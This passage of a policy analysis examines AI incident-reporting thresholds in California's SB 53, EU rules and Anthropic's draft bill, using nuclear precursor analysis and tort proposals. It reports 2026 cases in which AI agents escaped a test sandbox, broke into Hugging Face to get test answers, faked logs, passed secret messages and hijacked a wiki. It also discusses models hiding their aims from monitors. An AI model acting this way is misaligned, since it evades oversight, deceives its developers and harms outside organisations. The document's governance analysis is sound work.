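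The panel found that BP mistook the great improvement in its personal safety record for evidence that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as teaching people to hold the handrail on stairs, don't prevent process failures such as a tower overfilling.

Texas City is often, and rightly, used as an argument against the triangle, but it also supports studying precursors. The unit that exploded had what the CSB calls a long history of releases, fires and other incidents. The Baker panel found that BP's management system did not ensure timely compliance with the company's own standards in several areas, including the investigation of near misses. BP could have learned a lot from the unit's earlier incidents, but it relied on personal injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

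The industry has since changed what it counts. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute released a standard with four tiers of process safety indicators, the top two of which are suitable for public reporting. BP's directors began to track overdue inspections, fires, releases of flammable gas, and any escape of a substance from its pipe or vessel, whether or not anyone was injured.

SB 53's list of pathways excludes most minor AI incidents that are unlikely to share causes with the largest disasters. Within the listed pathways, however, the law still defines catastrophic risk by casualties or cost.

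### How close an event came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor program ranks events at nuclear plants by the probability that they would have led to damage to the reactor's core, rather than by casualties. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

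There are two versions of the calculation. If something has actually gone wrong, such as a power cut at the plant, analysts estimate the chance of core damage given that event and any other failures that came with it. If inspectors merely discover a fault, for example a backup generator that would not have started at any time in the last three months, analysts estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the same three cut-offs for both:

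- a precursor has a probability of at least 1 in a million;
- an important precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000;
- a significant precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

For events of the first type, the NRC sets the lowest bar at 1 in a million or the risk from a standard kind of shutdown at the same plant, whichever is greater. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 led to a 6 in a million probability of core damage. The bar for Waterford was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

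*Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter 2021), a good example of the method, examines the storm that hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's connections to outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer, reducing the flow of cooling water to one of the generators until operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power came back after about 25 hours. The core was undamaged, and inspectors found no violation that was more than minor.

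Hunter nevertheless put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, just below the threshold for a significant precursor. For each possible route from the power cut to core damage, he multiplied the probabilities of the steps, then added up the results. On the most likely route, which contributed about 35% of the total, both diesels fail, then two separate systems that pump water into the reactor fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. Hunter calculated that the total would have been roughly ten times higher without the portable pumps and generators the plant kept in reserve.

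The steps on a route are often not independent. The plant had two strainers, and the storm was driving debris toward both, so Hunter assumed that about 13% of strainer blockages would affect both at once. Multiplying two small probabilities as if they were independent would have made the plant look much safer than it was.

A regulator that looked only for casualties or rule-breaking would have ignored the storm at Duane Arnold. The NRC's method also screens out most of what plants report. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) identifies ten precursors for 2024 from inspections and the 165 reports that plants filed. Of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk, and one of those was the Duane Arnold storm. If other technologies follow this pattern, regulators can learn a great deal about the largest disasters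 from a few small events but almost nothing from most of them.

The method would be hard to copy for AI. The NRC's analysts have the design of every plant and long records of how often pumps and generators fail. Even so, they lacked good reliability data for the portable equipment at Duane Arnold, so Hunter assumed it was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. For AI, nearly every number would be such a guess. AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage, which engineers can define exactly and everyone recognises as most of the way to disaster. The closest equivalent might be a model running on servers that its developer doesn't control.

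An AI regulator could still ask the questions behind the method: how many defences remained when the event ended, and what might have defeated them together? Rough answers are often possible without knowing any of the probabilities.

### The same test for AI disasters

The table applies the test to three kinds of AI disaster. It compares an event with about 50 casualties to one that causes extinction.

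| Pathway | Steps in both | Further steps needed for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | a model gives expert help; someone makes and releases the pathogen undetected | the disease spreads worldwide, defeats medicine and quarantine, and reaches isolated groups |
| Autonomous cyberattack | a model finds weaknesses, breaks in and avoids detection | the damage lasts, covers almost every country, and somehow kills people who were never online |
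| Loss of control | a model pursues an aim its developer did not intend, and gets past monitoring | the model withstands every attempt to stop it and gains the means to kill everyone |

Small and large attacks with pathogens share many of their early steps. Suppose a man persuades a chatbot to help him grow a bacterium that doesn't spread between people, and he infects 50 people at a conference. The company could have stopped him by training the model to refuse or by noticing what he was asking, and a laboratory supplier could have checked his order. These precautions would also help against someone making a pandemic virus. But the attack would give health officials no practice in containing a contagious disease. An outbreak of an engineered virus that doctors stopped after 50 cases would be a much closer precursor to a pandemic, because the difference between the two would depend mostly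 on how well the virus spread and how quickly people responded.

Even for the early steps, the elasticity is probably below 1. Precautions that stop a lone amateur may not stop a well-funded team of biologists, who are more likely to be able to make something that could threaten humanity.

Cyberattacks are weaker precursors. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers may kill 60 people, and a longer attack on a country's electricity could kill far more. But it's hard to see how an attack on computers could cause extinction by itself, since survivors could repair or replace the machines. It matters mainly as a stage in some other disaster, such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI's escape from its developer. Investigators should therefore worry much more about a model that steals $2,000 on its own, for a purpose its users never gave it, than about a large theft that people directed.

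The number of casualties is least informative for the loss-of-control pathway, because nearly all the steps that small and large disasters share happen before anyone is hurt. A model has to acquire the wrong aim, conceal what it is doing and reach computers that its developer doesn't control. Whether it then disables a hospital depends partly on which computers it happens to reach.

The treacherous turn also weakens the premise here. Monitoring that catches a careless model may fail against a careful one. If a developer responds to an incident by training the model not to do whatever got it caught, the model may keep its aim and become better at hiding it. The elasticity of that precaution could be zero or negative. Other responses, such as giving the model fewer permissions or making its weights harder to copy, would limit the model regardless of its aim or how well it hides it, though a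 sufficiently capable model might get around these too.

Whether a small disaster is useful depends on both its cause and how people respond to it. The same AI escape could lead one company to redesign its security and another to add a filter that hides the symptom.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, bases a rule for lawsuits on the idea of shared causes. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, and the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to be careful. That reason disappears for disasters too large for compensation to be feasible, and Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that these account for most of the expected harm from AI. Making several companies jointly liable doesn't solve this if, in Weil's words, "no one is alive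 to sue or be sued".

Weil proposes charging companies for the largest disasters in advance, through lawsuits over smaller ones. When an AI system causes an ordinary injury, the court would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, for the much larger harm that the company risked at the same time. Existing American law doesn't allow this. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims generally have to prove negligence and that punitive damages are tightly limited. He would hold developers liable without proof of negligence and make punitive damages more widely available and more flexible.

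Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out how the terms of his formula should affect a company's incentives. In its simplest form, reconstructed from that description, the formula is

P = N × C / C_T

where P is the punitive award to one victim and C is that victim's ordinary compensation. C_T is the total compensation that the company should have expected to pay when it took the risk, allowing for the chance that nothing would go wrong. N is the expected cost of the harm too large to compensate. If the company expects to pay C_T in compensation, it also expects to pay exactly N in punitive damages. It can't reduce that bill by reducing only the small harms, unless it eliminates them altogether, but it can by reducing N.

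Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million for each life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so N is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a smaller incident that does $1 million of ordinary damage. C_T is then $10,000, and if the incident happens, the punitive award is

$80 billion × $1 million / $10,000 = $8 trillion.

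The size of the smaller incident does not affect the award. If the incident did $100 million of damage, C_T would be $1 million and the award would still be $8 trillion, because the rule divides $80 billion by the incident's 1% chance of happening. No company could pay $8 trillion, which is about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year.

An award that a company can't pay in full doesn't fully deter it. If the company's assets are worth $100 billion, it loses $100 billion whether the award is that much or $8 trillion. With a 1% chance of an incident, its expected loss is $1 billion, one-eightieth of the $80 billion the rule is meant to charge.

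Weil's answer is to require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. He proposed this in a February 2026 talk, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer would then pay for the risk through its premiums, before anything went wrong, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the model and charge less for a safer one. But no insurer could pay $8 trillion either, so insurance raises the limit on what the rule can charge but doesn't remove it.

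If a company and its insurers can pay at most M, the rule can charge the full N only if the chance of a smaller incident is at least N / M. For an N of $80 billion, that minimum is 80% if they can pay $100 billion and 8% if they can pay $1 trillion. The proposal therefore works best when smaller incidents are common. Weil concedes that it "wouldn't work very well" where they are rare, or where the people in charge expect them to be rare, and says he has no real sense of how common they will be. The rule does little to deter the share of extinction risk that would come without a smaller incident first, and Weil is unsure whether any politically viable policy would do much better.

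N is also hard to estimate. Juries often put a value on an injury, and Weil thinks the total expected compensation would not be too hard to estimate, but estimating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a very different task. If the victim's expert puts the chance at one in a million and the company's expert puts it at one in a billion, the award would be $8 trillion under the first estimate and $8 billion under the second, and a court has nothing like the NRC's models to help it choose between them.

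Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the ordinary harm would also have reduced the risk of harm too large to compensate. If a model misreads an X-ray, the best precaution is probably to train it on more X-rays, which would do nothing to prevent extinction, so the patient would get only ordinary compensation. If a model running a company's accounts steals from a supplier and conceals it from the auditors, the best precautions are better oversight and training that makes the model honest. Those might well reduce the risk of losing control of a more powerful model, so the punitive award could be enormous even if the theft was small and nobody was hurt.

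The rule thus uses elasticity for the sorting that SB 53 does with its list of pathways and its figure of 50. Weil regards liability as the main tool for governing AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules.

Weil also accepts that his rule could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without making a catastrophe much less likely. The formula would prevent this if companies could pay the full award, since N stays the same, but what they can pay is limited. Suppose the company with $100 billion adds a filter that cuts the chance of a small incident from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. The award for each incident rises tenfold, to $80 trillion, which the company still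 can't pay. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $100 million, so the filter is worth up to $900 million to the company.

This is why Weil wants the formula to weight elasticity heavily. If a court can tell that a cheap filter would have prevented the incident without making the model any safer, it should award little or nothing in punitive damages, so the company would gain little by installing the filter. But the court would have to know which precautions only hide the problem, and that is one of the hardest things to know about loss of control.

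## What the low figure caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

The third premise of the strategic argument is that a threshold of around 50 casualties brings smaller AI disasters, or the risk of them, under the law. The incidents of 2026 were the first test of this premise. That spring and summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of their developers' test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. They had evaded their developers' control and were hacking without supervision, two of the three pathways in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Yet none of the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

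### What a developer must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which frontier developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The table follows the wording in AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Kind of incident | Must someone come to harm first? | Does the figure of 50 matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury | No |
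| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No | Yes, because the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

It is not entirely clear how much harm the second kind requires. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes it to mean the full threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. But suppose a model's attack on a power grid could easily have killed hundreds of people and killed three. A prosecutor might argue that some harm has resulted from a catastrophic risk, though the company would reply that a risk of more than 50 casualties hasn't materialised until there are more than 50.

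The harm conditions also weaken the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help make nerve agents, and the company learns that the thieves plan to use it tomorrow. The theft isn't a critical safety incident until it injures someone, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Any sensible company would call the police, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

Legislators added these conditions late, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

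New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents as California does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's original threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage also determined which incidents counted. Under the new definition, a company must report an escaped model that injures even one person, but the lower threshold makes no difference if the model injures nobody.

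### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

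Nobody was hurt, which rules out the two kinds of incident that require a death or injury. The financial damage was also too limited to count as a billion-dollar catastrophe. The remaining kind of incident is deception, which a developer has to report only if the model meets three conditions.

One legal condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. There is now better evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined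 the attack.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but apparently not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition. Exempting everything that happens during a test would have been much worse, because developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

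The last condition, and the hardest to meet, is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI also increase the harm a model could do, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or destruction. With a different aim and target, though, the same agents might have disabled a hospital. Someone who thinks precursors matter will give that possibility a lot of weight, but SB 53 lets the developer judge first whether the condition is met.

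California officials decided that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs, so the case for reporting is probably stronger now than it looked then. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should exclude a mass escape of agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

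A lower severity threshold would hardly have helped, since nobody was hurt. The low figure helps a little with reporting, but only in the deception category, the one category that doesn't require harm. A lower number makes that category's last condition easier to meet, because it is easier to argue that the breach revealed a greater risk of an attack that injures one person than of one that injures 51, and easier to argue this for 51 than for the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

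### The hijacked German website

The Hugging Face breach is the best-known incident that SB 53 missed, but the public might not have learned much more about it if reporting had been mandatory. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. A mandatory report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the company was using the model internally.

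The case for mandatory reporting is stronger for incidents that companies don't disclose. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to each other. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement only in September, from Reuters. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such unintended behaviour. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident either.

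The wiki incident caused far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened earlier, when a warning is most useful. If OpenAI had recognised it in May and the law had required a report within 15 days, California would have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack, that OpenAI's agents were using other people's websites to communicate. Officials might have done nothing with the report, but they could have asked questions.

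It is still unclear what OpenAI knew at the time. Mission Local reports that the company had noticed irregular activity in May, but OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The two nonprofits also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded. A state agency with the power to investigate would not have had to accept those terms.

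### What the planning duty covered

The low figure was more useful for planning. Large developers' published plans must expressly cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. OpenAI therefore had to plan for this general kind of incident before the breach, and before anyone had been hurt.

SB 53 requires a company to consider the risk that hacking agents might cause $1 billion of damage. If the threshold had been hundreds of billions of dollars, the company could have argued that its agents were far from capable of that much damage and left them out of its plan. But when the same $1 billion figure is used to trigger reports, it mostly applies only after the harm has happened.

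The law does not require a plan to work. But if a large developer breaks its own plan or fails to report an incident, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

The public can't easily tell how well SB 53 is working. The summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office's first annual report on incidents, with anonymised and aggregated information, is due in 2027.

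SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents can warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services. An OpenAI engineer who had seen the agents faking their logs in June might therefore have had legal protection for reporting it, even if OpenAI had no duty to do so. But the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would have been hard to infer from a few odd log files.

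### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The Hugging Face breach might be an unusual case that no sensible drafter would have expected. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, provide some evidence that the problem is more general. They designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten incidents. It has eight criteria:

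1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of control? If so, escalate it immediately, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has it caused, and how severe is the harm on a scale of 1 to 5?
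6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The procedure escalated five of the incidents, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three. One of the five was a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool. One of the two alerts was for a near miss in which researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords.

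Gomez and colleagues were testing their own procedure, not SB 53. They chose the incidents and made the judgements themselves, so the results don't show that other assessors would agree. But if we apply SB 53's four categories to the same ten incidents, as the paper describes them, probably none would be reportable. Most injured nobody, and in the cases with deaths, the AI's role doesn't fit any of the categories. In one of those cases, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the AI had not caused the shooting.

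Many of these incidents have little to do with extinction, so a supporter of the strategic argument can accept that SB 53 leaves them out. Sexualised deepfakes, for instance, are a serious harm but a poor precursor to losing control of a superhuman AI. An alleged terrorist plot using the poison ricin is more relevant, but the procedure of Gomez and colleagues also left it out, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If investigators later found that a chatbot had helped, the procedure would have discarded the kind of precursor that the strategic argument is about.

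Gomez and colleagues identify four features that cause current laws to miss incidents. The most important one here is that many reporting triggers apply only after harm is confirmed. A company may see its model helping someone make a weapon without ever finding out whether that person used it, and the people who later treat the victims will probably know nothing about the model. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Their main precedent is the World Health Organization's rule for smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case because by the time there are 50 it may be too late.

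The laws also assess incidents one at a time. SB 53 includes this single-incident rule in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the rule affects the two categories that depend on that definition. Suppose 30 agents at three companies each escape for an hour, all from the same cause, and each does $50 million of damage. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single escape comes close to the $1 billion threshold. The shared cause might still be a more useful warning than one larger accident. EU rules for the financial sector require firms to combine related computer failures with the same root cause, so a working model exists.

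The remaining features are thresholds that are hard to test in practice, and rules that miss continuous harm because they were written for sudden events. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This did not become an incident on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for such harms and requiring a report when the rate rises well above it. The same method could work for the rate at which AI agents try to evade monitoring, which matters more for extinction risk.

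Two of the paper's quotations from SB 53 don't match the law's reporting rules. Gomez and colleagues write that a theft of model weights counts if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but the reporting definition requires death or bodily injury. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, that category would not require the company to report the theft. Property damage counts in a separate definition in California's Labor Code, which SB 53 uses to decide which employees get whistleblower protection. They also omit the deception category's conditions about evaluations and catastrophic risk, which makes it sound like a general duty to report deceptive models. Because the law is narrower than these quotations suggest, the gap Gomez and colleagues found is larger than they say.

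### One death is enough in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has no threshold of 50. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
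- serious harm to property or the environment.

There is also no list of pathways. In the earlier example of the 200 patients, the first death would already meet the EU's definition.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition still depends mainly on actual harm and excludes near misses. The EU in effect lowers SB 53's casualty figure from 50 to 1, yet a harmless escape may still not count. This is good evidence that the problem with SB 53's reporting duty is the requirement of harm, and that a smaller number would not solve it.

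Under the AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must instead report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has published a reporting template for the general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

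Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach in Europe is disputable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to two obstacles. The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and it ties the reporting duty for general-purpose models to market access. Someone who thinks the duty applied could reply that the agents were no longer just taking a test once they had entered another company's servers, but would also have to show that the damage to Hugging Face was serious harm to property, for which the Act sets no monetary threshold.

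OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the German wiki. A spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The report doesn't prove that the law required one, since a careful company might file when in doubt. Even so, the EU's vague duty, which has no casualty figure, may have led to a report when California's more exact duty did not.

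### The proposed repair

In September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which asked state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, the recommendations were to include ways to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had already called for a stronger SB 53 in August.

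The recommendations appeared on time, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The California Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the recommendations, companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The agency also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. SB 53 had included contractors until a late amendment removed them.

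The wider range of incidents matters much more than the shorter deadline. Under the present definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face incident even with a 48-hour deadline. A short deadline also means that the first report will contain less. The public did not learn until late August that the agents had faked their logs.

None of this is law yet. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom's office has drafted a bill and wants legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office.

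Arnold and Llerena make a more detailed proposal, using event-based triggers. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. Because loss of control and deception are hard to define, companies would also have to report, without having to prove either, events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach seems to qualify in several ways.

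Their main argument is that a company often can't know whether an incident demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it. SB 53 makes the company answer that question before it has to report, even though the report is meant to help answer it. The American nuclear regulator avoids this problem because plants report first and its analysts judge the danger afterwards.

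Near-miss reporting is normal in aviation and other high-risk industries but rare for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information through August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The costs of reporting harmless events

The obvious drawback of a low threshold is the number of reports it would produce. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and that an agent tries to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000. If the company had to report every attempt, it would send 36,500 reports a year. The nuclear regulator had 165 plant reports to sort through in 2024. An AI regulator that had to find ten important incidents among 36,500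 reports might well miss them.

Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the burden. Companies could report routine events together every few months, with less information about each, and save detailed reports for serious ones. In an emergency, they could send a short notice and explain the incident once it was under control. Legislators could let a state agency adjust the list of reportable events, so that companies stop reporting a type of failure that everyone understands. For the cheating agents, a quarterly count might be enough, with a separate report for any agent that reached a computer outside the test.

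A vague trigger such as "unexpected" behaviour depends on what the company expected, so a company that expects its models to misbehave would have less to report. A precise trigger is easier to enforce. An inspector can check, for example, whether a fire in a mine burned for more than half an hour. "An agent gained access to a computer that its operator had not authorised it to use" is nearly as clear. But a precise list reflects the incidents that legislators already know about, and an agent may do something that isn't on it. A law probably needs both a precise list to cover most cases and a vaguer clause for surprises.

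Either kind of trigger relies on the developer to notice the event and describe it honestly. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the early signs of danger before anyone else, and have the least reason to report them. If the duty begins when a company discovers an incident, the company can reduce the number it must report by monitoring its models less. Wider triggers would increase the incentive to do this. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments, and recommend a minimum standard for them so that companies can't avoid a report by skipping the assessment.

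People outside the company can fill only part of the gap. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. If the law's trigger had covered the attack, Hugging Face could have reported it to the state immediately, but the state would still have needed OpenAI to say whose agents they were.

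## The same figure as a condition for stopping a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that would create that power and use SB 53's figure to limit it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage.

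SB 53 requires companies to plan for disasters that cause roughly 50 or more casualties, while Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only to prevent a disaster of roughly that size or larger. A threshold that is low for requiring a plan may be high for allowing the government to stop a model.

### What Anthropic's draft would do

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft, which Politico had revealed that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the procedure described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.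 The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

Under the draft, an enumerated risk has to reach one of the two figures and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 also lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model about to help someone release nerve gas in a railway station would apparently not qualify under the draft, regardless of how many people were at risk.

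The draft is also narrower than the policy it came from. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, listed a fourth category, automated research that could make the other three risks worse. Its options for enforcement included letting an agency act when an evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", whether or not the harm was imminent, or when the company had failed to complete a required evaluation. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of top models should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Such a rule could stop a model long before anyone could prove that it was about to injure 51 people.

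Under the draft bill, no other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Baker Botts, the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Much of SB 53, the California law that the bill's figure comes from, concerns risk disclosure and incident reporting, so the bill would displace much of that law.

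The draft would use a casualty figure for stopping a model but a separate trigger for reporting. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If the final wording matches his description, they would have to report something like the Hugging Face breach, even though it hurt nobody.

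### Imminence as a second threshold

The figure of 50 concerns how bad a disaster would be, and a precursor can reveal a great deal about that without meeting the separate requirement of imminence. After the Hugging Face breach, officials had good reason to worry about what similar agents might do next, but they would have struggled to persuade a judge that OpenAI's agents were about to injure more than 50 people. Lowering the figure to five would hardly have helped, because the agents were not about to injure five people either.

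Danger may also become imminent only when it is too late for shutting down the model to help. Suppose a terrorist spends a year making a pathogen with a model's help. By the time he is ready to release it, he already has the instructions, so shutting down the model won't stop him. It would make an attack harder for the next terrorist, but that attack isn't imminent yet. A cyberattack might be over before the judge has read the petition. And if a model has copied itself to servers that its developer doesn't control, the developer can't fully obey an order to switch it off.

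An order to stop a model is most useful while the developer still controls it and the damage has not begun, which is also when imminence is hardest to prove.

How widely the condition applies depends on whether the harm itself must be imminent or only the risk of it. A model with weak safeguards creates a risk as soon as the public can use it, even if the first attack is a year away. Cimino describes the aim as letting the department seek to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", which fits the wider reading. But a judge would probably want clearer words than "imminent risk" before shutting down a major product on that basis.

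### The dispute over the draft

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, thinks the draft would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin calls the condition for stopping a model "an absurdly high bar", partly because of the figure. He also objects that the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give that explanation no deference. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer and others, but it would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

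Calvin also objects that the draft seems to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model. State courts already have general powers to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous, with no minimum of 50 casualties. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz notes in a later post. The states may well lose. But if Calvin is right about the draft, it would block state court orders that could address precursors, leaving only the power with the 50-casualty minimum, which can't address them.

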